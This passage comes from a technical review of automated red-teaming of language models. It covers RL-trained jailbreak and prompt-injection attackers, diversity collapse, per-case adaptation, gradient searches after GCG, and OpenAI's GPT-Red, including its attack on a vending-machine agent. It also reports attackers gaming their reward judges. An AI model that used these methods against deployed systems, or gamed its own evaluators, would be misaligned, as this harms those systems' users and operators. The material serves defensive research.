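The gain was 51 points on familiar goals and 8 on new ones. These gains aren't directly comparable because the judges differ, and garak's detectors miss some successes. In a few cases, the prompts written for a new goal had drifted from what the detector checked for, so every attacker scored zero. Another model, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals, but validation on the familiar goals would not have selected it.

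Part of the shortfall is overfitting. Success on the familiar goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but on some new goals it peaked earlier and then fell. This is the same kind of generalization gap seen with images, but here it is between familiar and new goals.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found no such drop when the new goals resembled the old ones. They trained a single-turn Qwen2.5-14B attacker on AdvBench requests, and it succeeded on 79.1% of held-out AdvBench requests and 79.5% of HarmBench requests under the same judge. Its success rate on HarmBench fell against models not used in its training, to 67.5% for Phi-4-mini, 61.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 68.5% for Gemma-2-9B. The attacker seems to have learned a way of presenting harmful requests that works across many requests and models, but this doesn't help much when the goal is to produce a particular kind of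 faulty code.

The general red-teaming model's attacks were slightly less diverse than those of its untrained base. Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity by the average similarity between successful attacks on the same goal. Among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse. Diversity may have fallen only slightly because each training prompt supplied a different example and a different disguise, and the attacks usually followed both.

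The researchers then added a reward for attacks that differed from the untrained model's. In one run, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals and more often on new ones, and its attacks were more diverse than the untrained model's. With the settings that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker was almost useless. Both runs weighted the two rewards equally, and the researchers lacked the compute to try other weightings.

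In earlier experiments, attackers were trained on a single goal, with a garak detector as the reward. For malware, the detector checked only whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask for vaguely described scripts. The target model wrote them without refusing, and the detector counted them as successes. A narrow reward can therefore make an attacker repetitive and harmless while its measured success rises.

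### When diversity falls

Two papers from November 2026 track the collapse in attack diversity after each training update. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to attack Phi-4-mini with a reward based only on success, while also training the defender to refuse attacks that had worked. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 test requests. Tava measured the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the same figure for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training.

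| Run | Spread kept after 24 updates | Success on the first attempt, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 4% and 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0% and 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0% and 77% |

The spread fell by 37% to 39% in all three runs, but not steadily. It rose to 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and to 1.66 after the second in run 2. It first fell below 0.75 at update 12 in run 1, update 10 in run 2 and update 11 in run 3. The early rise resembles the one in the three-attack example, although the first updates were also very noisy. In the same period, attacks that present the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes to 63%.

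Some of the fall comes from length, because attacks in two runs roughly doubled in length and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the runs had kept 0.68 to 0.72 of their spread. Tava also stopped training after seeing that the latest checkpoints had fallen below the 0.75 threshold, so the reported intervals understate the uncertainty.

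The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), examines where in training the narrowing starts. One possible cause was the defender, which might leave the attacker with fewer working attacks by learning to refuse the common ones. Tava therefore ran the same training with a fixed defender, and also with the attacker's learning rate halved.

| Version | Spread kept, 12 updates | Spread kept, 24 updates | Attacks that succeed, 12 updates | Attacks that succeed, 24 updates |
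|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender also trains | 0.89 | 0.55 | 50% | 84% |
| Defender fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 61% | 67% |
| Defender trains, attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against the fixed defender, so a changing defender can't be the main cause. The changing defender delayed the narrowing by about six updates but did not prevent it. The halved learning rate delayed it further, but this attacker was also learning more slowly. At equal success rates, it kept less spread than the attacker whose defender trained at the normal rate.

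Each version ran only once, which weakens the comparison at 12 updates. The first two versions were identical until the defender's first update, yet their spread already differed by 0.16 by then. The agreement at 24 updates is more convincing because earlier runs with different random seeds had also come close together by that point.

The records suggest that the reward is the cause. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer to one another than attacks in general were. An attack whose nearest neighbour in the previous batch had succeeded was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, and this difference was the same whether or not the defender had just changed. Late in training, one four-word opening accounted for more than 80% of the attacks in the versions with the normal learning rate. Attacks with that opening succeeded about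 60% of the time, and the others about half the time.

An advantage of ten points is enough because of how the training rule, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores attacks. The attacker writes 16 attacks on one request, and each attack's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attack succeeds, it scores +3.9 and each failure scores −0.26. If 15 succeed, each success scores +0.26 and the one failure scores −3.9. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every score is zero. So GRPO strongly rewards the first kind of attack that works, and once most attacks work, it strongly punishes the few that fail. Tava's scores followed this pattern in the run where the defender was also being trained. Attacks with the common opening scored above average at first, and attacks without it scored below average later.

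The KL penalty was too weak to stop this. With its weight of 0.005, a ten-point advantage in success multiplies an attack's relative probability under p* by exp(20), or nearly 500 million. Training stopped long before that optimum, so the number of updates and the learning rate determined how narrow the attacker became. Tava did not change the reward or measure how each update altered the probability of fixed attacks, so this account fits the evidence but isn't proven.

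### Amortization or reward

Training mostly reduced the diversity of attacks in these experiments, which suggests that amortization is not what makes attackers diverse. The untrained model wrote more varied attacks than the attacker trained from it, both in Padmakumar and colleagues' experiments and in Tava's runs. The Gopher attackers became less diverse as the penalty keeping them close to their starting model weakened. Most of the variety in a red-teaming model comes from the language model it started as, and training with a success-only reward reduces it.

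Amortization can even make attacks more alike. In Tava's second study, when both models trained, the distance between attacks fell from 0.21 to 0.11 for the same request and from 0.23 to 0.14 for different requests. The generator uses the same weights for every request, so a pattern that works on some requests spreads to the rest. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks similarly put nearly the same pattern on every photograph. A search that starts afresh on each request doesn't carry patterns from one request to another, though it may still find the same weakness each time.

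Training can preserve or increase the variety of attacks if the reward or the attacker's training prompts encourage it. Giving the attacker separate goals varies its attacks across inputs, and rewarding it for differing from earlier attempts varies them on a single input. The evidence for the second method is weaker, because Padmakumar and colleagues' extra reward helped one run and ruined another. Attackers trained in self-play, such as GPT-Red, face a target that keeps changing. Tava's evidence suggests that this delays the loss of variety but doesn't replace a reward for variety.

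## Attackers whose weights are updated during the attack

Reinforcement learning and amortization are separate choices, though most red-teaming models combine them by learning from rewards on many requests and then attacking with fixed weights. Reinforcement learning computes an update from rewards when gradients can't pass through the target or the text. Amortization makes one set of weights serve many cases. An attacker can also use reinforcement learning on a single case, searching over its own weights, and discard the updated weights before the next case. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds an attacker of this kind and compares it with a frozen copy that makes the same number of attempts.

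### Reinforcement learning on a single case

Let Rᵢ(a) be the reward for attack a on case i, where an attacker with weights φ draws a at random. Amortized training solves one problem for all n cases:

maximize (1/n) Σᵢ E[Rᵢ(a)] over a single φ

A per-case attacker solves n separate problems:

maximize E[Rᵢ(a)] over φᵢ, for each i

A flexible enough attacker can reach the per-case maximum by putting all its probability on the best attack. The capacity gap then disappears because the weights don't have to suit other cases, and the generalization gap disappears because the attacker is never used on a new case. The training gap, the third part of the amortization gap, remains. It can be large because the attacker starts over on every case and has few attempts to learn from.

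Losing variety also matters less for a per-case attacker, which needs only one success, than for a red-teaming model, which misses other weaknesses if it repeats one attack. Tava found that attacks resembling earlier successes succeed more often than others, and a per-case attacker can exploit this. Losing variety hurts it only if that happens before any attack has worked.

| | One set of weights for many cases | A new search for each case |
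|---|---|---|
| Gradients from the target | Baluja and Fischer's image generators | PGD, GCG |
| Rewards only | The Gopher red-teaming models | Red-TTT |

*PIPETTE* (2026), which studies prompt injection, makes a similar distinction between two uses of reinforcement learning. In one, an attacker trains a policy online from the deployed agent's responses on the task under attack. In the other, a defender runs red-teaming offline to collect attacks for adversarial training.

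Some attackers don't fit neatly into one column. *Red-Bandit* (2025) trains several small sets of add-on weights beforehand and only chooses among them during the attack. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains one attacker for each target model, and when the attacker returns to a training example, its instructions include the best attack it has found for that example so far. The paper treats attacks on training examples as the stronger threat, and on those examples the attacker works much like a per-case search.

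### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used reinforcement learning in this way as one of four methods for attacking 12 published defences. Some of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and the rest rely on a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

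All four methods repeatedly propose attacks, score them, select the best and then make an update that differs by method. GCG updates the attack string. The search method updates a database of earlier attempts, which a language model with fixed weights uses to write new ones. In the reinforcement-learning method, the attacker makes several attempts per session and sees the target's reply and a score after each one. The training rule GRPO then updates the attacker's weights across many sessions on the same case. Human attackers revise their own ideas.

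The paper doesn't say whether the weights return to their starting values before the next case, so some learning may carry over. It does show learning during a single attack. Against Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether a model can still carry out a secret instruction, the attacker's early attempts scored very low. Midway through, a few partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into a text that got past the detector. The reward was the average result over many inputs to the same task, so the attack was not fitted to a single input.

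The table shows the reported success rates that are comparable or nearly comparable. A dash means the paper gives no rate for that pairing.

| Target | Reinforcement learning | Gradients | Search | Humans, collectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, a prompt optimized to prevent harmful replies | 98% | 96% | – | – |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | – | – | – |
| StruQ, a model trained to ignore injected instructions | 100% | – | – | – |
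| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a hardened model, on agent tasks | – | – | 96% | – |
| 29 agent scenarios with various models and defences | – | – | 69% | 100% |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because Nasr and colleagues chose for each defence the attack they thought most likely to work. They warn that the numbers aren't comparable across defences. No defence was attacked with both reinforcement learning and search. RPO was the only one attacked with both gradients and reinforcement learning, and the two-point difference there is too small to matter, especially since the paper doesn't match the two attacks' budgets.

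Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text, because the space of prompts is huge and discrete and small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They also point to the computation required. GCG's default run tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates for one short suffix. Their own gradient attack was the 2023 version of GCG, which they ran only against RPO, so the 96% doesn't itself support the recommendation.

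The circuit-breaker result suggests that training against the defended model matters. Nasr and colleagues' attacker learned from the defended model. AmpleGCG-Plus, which had learned from suffixes that worked on undefended models, failed on all 100 of its test requests against the same kind of defence. The two tests used different requests and budgets, so the size of the difference means little.

The comparison with humans comes from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search had one run of up to 800 queries. Many people trying independently can break a scenario even if each is unlikely to. Against GPT-5 mini, no more than 1.4% of submissions succeeded in any challenge. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which did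 better than the other two participants. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and the researchers expected several independent runs to do better than one.

### Gradient search after GCG

Several papers from 2026 agree that GCG's basic step is weak. GCG ranks a replacement token by multiplying the gradient with the change in the token's embedding, so the score depends on the length of the change and how well it aligns with the direction of improvement. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that a long, badly aligned change can outrank a short, well-aligned one. For example, a change of length 10 with an alignment of 0.3 scores 3, while one of length 2 with an alignment of 0.9 scores 1.8. GCG also predicts the effect of the longer change less accurately, because the gradient is reliable only near the current token. TAO-Attack puts alignment first and reports higher success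 in fewer steps. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) also attributes GCG's failures on complicated goals and heavily defended models to noisy candidates. It proposes using a diffusion language model, which can suggest a token at any position based on the text on both sides.

Learning can also speed up a search without replacing it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses a small linear map to estimate GCG's gradient from the forward pass, which saves the backward pass. The search still tests candidates on the true loss, so an imprecise estimate can make it miss good candidates but not accept bad ones. The method amortizes only the gradient step, and the rest of the search runs from scratch on each input.

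The largest improvement comes from *Claudini* (2026), in which coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, wrote and tested new search algorithms. They started from 33 published methods, and every algorithm ran with the same amount of compute. The agents developed one set of algorithms on three models of about 7 billion parameters by trying to make the models output random tokens. The researchers then used the best of these against Meta-SecAlign-70B to make it output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The best new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the strongest earlier method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. In a separate test on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harm, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests and the best earlier one on 47.5%.

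Tuning alone accounts for part of the progress. On the random-token task, the strongest earlier method reached an average loss of 3.78 with its published settings and 1.70 after tuning, while the agents' best algorithm reached 0.12. The agents mostly recombined existing ideas and rarely introduced new ones. Improvements reported for one setting didn't always carry over to others. TAO-Attack had the lowest training loss of the earlier methods listed for the safeguard model, but succeeded on only 30% of the held-out requests.

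These results weaken the case against gradient attacks, because the version Nasr and colleagues tested was much weaker than the best gradient attacks. They don't reverse it, because Claudini's algorithms need the target's weights and gradients, and the paper doesn't compare them with reinforcement learning or with search by a language model. Nasr and colleagues' search had reached a 96% success rate on Meta-SecAlign-70B without gradients, on the arguably harder task of making an agent take an unwanted action. Since two very different methods break this model almost every time, ranking them would require a target that resists at least one of them.

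### Adapting a small set of weights to each case

Hu and colleagues' experiment is better controlled because the attackers they compare differ in only one respect. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and added a small set of trainable weights called an adapter. The attacker writes a group of attacks on one harmful request, a reward function scores the target's replies, and the adapter is updated before the attacker writes the next group. After 120 attempts, the adapter is reset, so nothing carries over to the next request or target. The method needs only the target's replies, not its weights.

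Hu and colleagues use a graded reward, which gives partial credit to replies that go some way towards the request. With a reward for success alone, the attacker would learn nothing from a group of attacks that all failed.

Red-TTT also changes how the update treats attacks that are merely above average. Suppose four attacks earn rewards of 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Subtracting the mean reward gives about −0.58, +0.03, +0.13 and +0.43, so training makes three of them more probable. Red-TTT instead gives each attack a share proportional to exp(β · reward) and subtracts an equal share, here 1/4. With β = 4, the scores are about −0.24, −0.12, −0.05 and +0.41, so only the best attack becomes more probable. This suits a search that needs one success rather than a good average. The attacker also keeps training on the best attacks from earlier groups.

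The frozen control uses the same starting attacker and makes 120 attempts without updates. Hu and colleagues tested the adaptive and frozen attackers on 200 HarmBench requests, with three starting attackers and four target models (Llama-3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). On average, adaptation raised ASR from 55.9% to 72.4%. ASR rose in all 12 combinations, by 9 to 23 points. The table averages the results over the four targets.

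| Starting attacker | One attempt | 120 attempts, frozen | 120 attempts, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with a plain instruction | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a published rewriting method | 10.0% | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, trained offline with reinforcement learning | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |

Jailbreak-R1 is an amortized attacker built on the same Qwen model, so the first and last rows separate the effects of the two uses of reinforcement learning. At 120 attempts, offline training added 23 points to the plain attacker and adaptation added 19. Together they added 41, nearly the sum of the two, so training on many requests in advance apparently didn't replace learning from the request at hand. The 23 points may not all come from training, since Jailbreak-R1 also reasons before writing an attack and uses different instructions.

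The combination is semi-amortized, as is starting an image search from SPARK's output, and again it does better than either part alone. Hu and colleagues suggest carrying adaptation over from one request to the next but didn't test this.

### More draws or better draws

Hu and colleagues tested how far extra attempts alone would go by drawing 2,048 attacks per request from the frozen attacker against Llama-3-8B. Its success rate was 49% after 120 draws and rose more slowly after that, so it needed about 17 times as many draws to reach the 66% that Red-TTT reached with 120. They measured this on only one combination and don't claim that the factor holds elsewhere.

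If the frozen curve follows the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues described, these two points imply an exponent of about 0.19. This rough estimate suggests that the attacker almost never writes a working attack for many of the remaining requests. More sampling would find such attacks only slowly, whereas an update can make a rare kind of attack common. Across the 12 combinations, Red-TTT broke 23% to 69% of the requests that the frozen attacker had failed to break. A second run of the frozen attacker would probably also have broken some of these by chance.

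Red-TTT and the frozen control make the same number of attacks, but Red-TTT uses more computation because it also trains the adapter and scores every reply. Part of its reward comes from asking the target model to grade the reply, so it queries the target about twice as often as the control does. The extra queries can't explain the gain on Llama-3-8B, because on the estimated power law another 120 frozen draws would raise success only from 49% to about 54%. They do add to the expense for an attacker who pays for each query to a closed model.

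PAIR and TAP, which show the attacker its earlier attempts and their scores but don't update its weights, averaged between 5% and 25% on each target with the same budget, well below independent draws from the frozen attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search also keeps its feedback in the prompt, but it broke most of its targets using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model than Qwen2.5-7B. A strong model may be able to use feedback that a small one can't, in which case updating weights would help small attackers most. Neither paper tests this.

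The attacker's own safety training may also explain part of the gain. In one of Hu and colleagues' two case studies, the attacker's best attempts were refusals for the first several rounds. Adaptation first got it to write attacks, and then some began to succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found similar self-censorship in a reasoning model. A frozen attacker without refusals would have been a useful control. Refusals probably don't explain the whole gain, because Jailbreak-R1 had already been trained to attack and still gained about 18 points.

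### How much of the gain comes from fitting the judge

In the final test, a reply counts as a success if the HarmBench classifier gives it a probability above one half and it contains no stock refusal phrase. The classifier's probability is also the main part of the reward, so Red-TTT could learn to write attacks whose replies the classifier wrongly accepts. The frozen attacker can also benefit from the classifier's mistakes, since it gets 120 draws, but it can't learn to cause them more often.

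Hu and colleagues checked this by giving the final replies to a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training. It first answered the same question as the classifier, then applied a stricter rubric that required the reply to be useful for the harmful purpose. The table averages their results for the plain attacker over the four targets.

| Judge | Frozen | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
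| HarmBench classifier, also used in the reward | 38.1% | 57.2% | 19.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, same question | 25.2% | 34.5% | 9.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, stricter rubric | 18.0% | 25.5% | 7.5 points |

The adapted attacker stayed ahead on every target under both rubrics. Stricter judging cut the gain from adaptation by half or more in percentage points, although Hu and colleagues conclude that it lowers the success rates but not the effect. On individual targets, the gain was 17 to 22.5 points with the original classifier, 4 to 13 with the second judge and 3.5 to 11 with the stricter rubric. The ratio between the two attackers' success rates changed less, from 1.5 with the classifier to about 1.4 with Gemini.

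Both attackers' results depend heavily on the judge. On gpt-oss-20b, the frozen attacker's success rate fell from 27.5% to 3.5% under the second judge, Gemini, and the adapted attacker's fell from 47.5% to 7.5%. The two judges therefore disagreed on most of the apparent successes on that target. Gemini may be wrong about some of them. It also saw only the one reply that each method delivered for a request, and the other 119 may include some it would have accepted.

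Removing the classifier's probability from the reward lowered ASR on Llama-3-8B from 66% to 46%, slightly below the frozen attacker's 49%. This result leaves open whether the gain came from fitting the judge or whether the classifier was the best available guide to harmful replies. Removing almost any other component lowered ASR by a similar amount. ASR was also 46% without the replayed attacks, and it was 50% with ordinary mean-subtracted scores. The method seems to depend on several choices working together. The researchers compared those choices on the same 200 requests they used for the main results.

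Trained attackers have exploited their scores in other studies too. In Nasr and colleagues' attack on StruQ, the attacker had to make the model output a chosen phrase. It learned that repeating a string many times raised the score without revealing anything about the defence, so the researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against the safety filters of a financial-services system. Their early manual checks confirmed fewer successes than the rewards had indicated. In some cases, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had credited an attack with breaking one policy when the reply had done something else wrong. Liu and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens.

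Red-TTT partly guards against such off-target successes by reducing the partial credit for attacks whose wording drifts from the original request. This penalty doesn't apply to the classifier's probability, which an attack can still raise by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. When replayed on another target, Red-TTT's attacks worked better than the frozen attacker's in two of three tests and equally well in the third, so they don't depend entirely on the model they were fitted to. Those tests used the HarmBench classifier again, so they can't distinguish better attacks from attacks that fool the judge. Training with one judge and using another to choose and score both attackers' best replies would measure the benefit of adaptation more cleanly.

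## GPT-Red: a trained attacker that also searches

Red-TTT learns from each case by updating its weights. GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026, keeps its weights fixed during an attack, but it can try drafts on the target and revise them based on the results. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to do this, so its weights can store a search procedure as well as a set of attacks. OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to attack its own browser agent in December 2025, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

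### One round of self-play

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains how the training works. Most of the training concerns prompt injection, both indirect and direct. In a direct injection, the attacker writes a chat message that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's.

GPT-Red trains against other language models, the defenders, which train at the same time. For an indirect injection, a round goes as follows:

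1. The trainer picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker (such as leaking simulated private data) and a place for the attack. This is usually one tool response or a few ordinary files.
2. GPT-Red writes a draft and sends it to the defender through a tool. The tool runs the defender on the draft and returns what it did, often with the probabilities of its tokens and scores from judge models.
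3. GPT-Red revises the draft as often as its query limit allows, then submits one final attack.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack kept to the rules. If it didn't, the reward is zero.
5. The defender runs with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. Both models update their weights.

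The drafts don't affect GPT-Red's reward, so a failed draft only uses up part of its query allowance. The defender can't do well by refusing everything, because it also has to finish the task.

With K defenders, the attacker's training problem is

maximize (1/K) Σ_d E[ R_d( A(x, h_d; φ) ) ] over φ

where R_d is the reward against defender d, x describes the case, h_d is the record of the test queries to that defender, and A is the attack that GPT-Red finally submits. The image generators received only x. Because GPT-Red also receives h_d, one set of weights can produce a different attack for each defender.

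Wallace and colleagues studied the method on a smaller scale, with an attacker trained without refusals and a small GPT-5 model as the defender. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker almost always broke every version of the defender more successfully than earlier ones did, so the two models weren't just cycling through the same strategies. The researchers also trained defenders against a frozen attacker, with and without test queries, but self-play produced the defenders most robust to held-out direct injections. This comparison is the clearest evidence that training the attacker matters, because the rest of the set-up stayed the same.

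### Why many defenders favour probing

Suppose there are nine defenders, each with a weakness that none of the others has, and the attacker doesn't know which one it is facing. If it submits an attack without testing, it can succeed at most one time in nine, or 11%. With three test queries, it can try three of the nine attacks and submit a fourth if they all fail, so it succeeds 44% of the time. With eight queries, it always succeeds.

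Against a single defender, one memorized attack would succeed every time without any queries, so training would give the attacker no reason to probe. The same is true of nine defenders that share a weakness. Training against a population therefore encourages probing only if the defenders fail in different ways, and Wallace and colleagues recommend including defenders that resist different types of attack.

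Their experiments are consistent with this reasoning. Attackers trained against a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. In a run without self-play, where only the attacker trained, it did well against its own defender but worse against others. Wallace and colleagues then trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each defender. However, it might have learned to recognize each defender from its replies and recall a stored attack, and the replay test can't distinguish that from working out a new one.

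RL-Hammer and PISmith are attackers trained by reinforcement learning against one target at a time. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attackers learn patterns that carry over between cases for the same target, but poorly to new targets. Training also often takes tens of thousands of queries to the target. PISmith adds an entropy bonus, which makes training more stable. Wang and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but their account matches what OpenAI saw with single defenders.

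Attackers of this kind can still be very strong on the model they train against. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, they broke undefended models nearly 100% of the time.

Training GPT-Red on many defenders took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and call this the largest safety training run that anyone has published. Part of the compute goes to the search, since an attack with q test queries requires q + 1 runs of the defender, and a run on a coding task can be long. They don't give the compute in GPU-hours, so outsiders can't calculate how many attacks it takes to offset the training compute.

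Wang and colleagues' own system, PIMiner, stores what it learns as text. After each set of attacks, a language model records the strategies that worked and the conditions in which they failed, and later attackers read the most relevant entries. With about ten queries per case, PIMiner succeeded on 61.9% of 21 prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1 and 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Knowledge can therefore carry over between cases without changing the attacker's weights. These results don't show whether PIMiner is better than GPT-Red, because the scenarios and query limits differ.

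### Sequential queries and independent draws

To test the value of searching, Wallace and colleagues compared sequential querying, in which the attacker saw the result of each attempt before writing the next, with best-of-N on direct injection tasks. Success rose with the number of queries for both methods. Sequential querying did better at equal query counts, and its lead was largest at high counts.

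The attacker in this test was a frozen model with instructions, not GPT-Red, so the result shows that feedback helps even without training, but not how well GPT-Red uses it. The sequential and independent attackers made the same number of queries, but the sequential one had more information because it learned from the defender's earlier responses.

Hu and colleagues had found the opposite with a small attacker. OpenAI's result supports the idea that only strong models can make good use of such feedback, although the studies also used different tasks and kinds of feedback.

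Feedback helps most when a failed attempt rules out many possibilities. In one logged run, GPT-Red extracted a secret four-digit code by repeatedly dividing the range of possible codes. If each answer halves the range, 14 queries are enough to find one code among 10,000, while trying codes one at a time takes about 5,000 on average. In another run, GPT-Red wrote a script that tried five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. GPT-Red then submitted one of the four reliable versions.

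These logs are the best evidence that GPT-Red searches for attacks rather than only reciting them. They also complicate the comparison with GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had a higher ASR at the same number of calls to the defender tool, and it tended to call the tool more. If it could also run scripts like this one in that test, the number of tool calls would understate how many queries it made.

### People, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red

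The comparison with human attackers uses scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. In that contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally with GPT-5.1 as the defender and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that announced the attacker, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender. It did considerably better when it could query, but not as well as GPT-Red.

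The 71-point lead over people is hard to interpret because neither the post nor the paper says how many attempts the 13% human success rate is based on. Wallace and colleagues describe a dataset in which each scenario comes with a human attack, which they replaced with a new one. If the 13% is the success rate of those stored attacks, the comparison is between one human attempt and a search by GPT-Red. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people collectively broke every scenario, even though few of their submissions succeeded.

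The original contestants also had to hide the attack from the user, but OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Red had to. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't generally better than people, since people may think of scenarios and kinds of attack that it misses.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more informative, because GPT-Red started from that model's weights. Comparing GPT-5.5 with and without queries shows what search adds before training, and comparing the two models with queries shows what training adds to search. The main comparison leaves out GPT-Red without queries, so it can't show how much of the improvement from training comes from better first drafts and how much from better searching.

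### Unfamiliar targets

The contest scenarios and goals were different from those in GPT-Red's training, so the 84% is a result on unfamiliar cases. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red in three other ways:

- **Older models.** They replayed attacks from the training run on GPT models that had not taken part in it, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often.
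- **A coding agent.** GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten new scenarios. Both could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding on harder ones. The researchers ran each attacker three times.
- **A vending machine.** An AI agent built by the company Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the live agent sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

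Together, these tests show better transfer than Wang and colleagues report for attackers trained on one target. But the older models and the coding agent all come from OpenAI's GPT family, so they may share weaknesses. The vending machine test is the most realistic, but it covers only one system and has no reported success rate. Its simulation also closely resembled the live agent, and an outside attacker might not be able to build one as accurate.

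The coding-agent test measured effort by the number of tokens the attacker used, which leaves out the compute used to train GPT-Red. However, GPT-5.5 had stopped making progress on the harder scenarios, so using it to avoid that training would not have produced the same result.

### How varied the attacks are

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks vary a lot, even across attempts on the same task, and that users can steer its style with examples or general guidance. They base this on reading the attacks and don't measure diversity, for example with the embedding distances that Tava used. The experiment with nine defenders shows that attacks differ between targets, but it used an early version of GPT-Red and doesn't measure variation across attempts on one target.

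An appendix contains eight randomly chosen attacks. They pursue different goals, including theft of money and login credentials, but this variety comes from the tasks the researchers set. At least three of the eight use the same basic trick, imitating the defender's own reasoning. The sample is too small to establish how often GPT-Red relies on this trick, but it shows why a count of similar attacks would be more useful than a general impression.

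GPT-Red's training doesn't depend on the diversity rewards used for other red-teaming models, so its variety has to come from the range of tasks and defenders. OpenAI's experience with single defenders is consistent with Tava's results. Wallace and colleagues say that adding more defenders helped, but they don't report how variety changed as they added them.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and had used earlier versions of the attacker on previous models. To test for memorization, the researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad area and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each test, and up to 89%. These attacks are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are much higher than in OpenAI's broader tests.

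GPT-5.6 also did well in the other tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks GPT-5.6 in the 2025 contest scenarios, with queries | under 4% average success per attempt |
| Stored human attacks from that contest | none succeeded, after the researchers corrected one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the defender's reasoning | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, GPT-5.1 5.2% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version |

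OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's other abilities did not suffer and that it did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways besides their robustness training, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without the attacks. The self-play experiment isolates the effect of the attacker, but only for direct injections on a smaller model.

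### Tests with outside attacks

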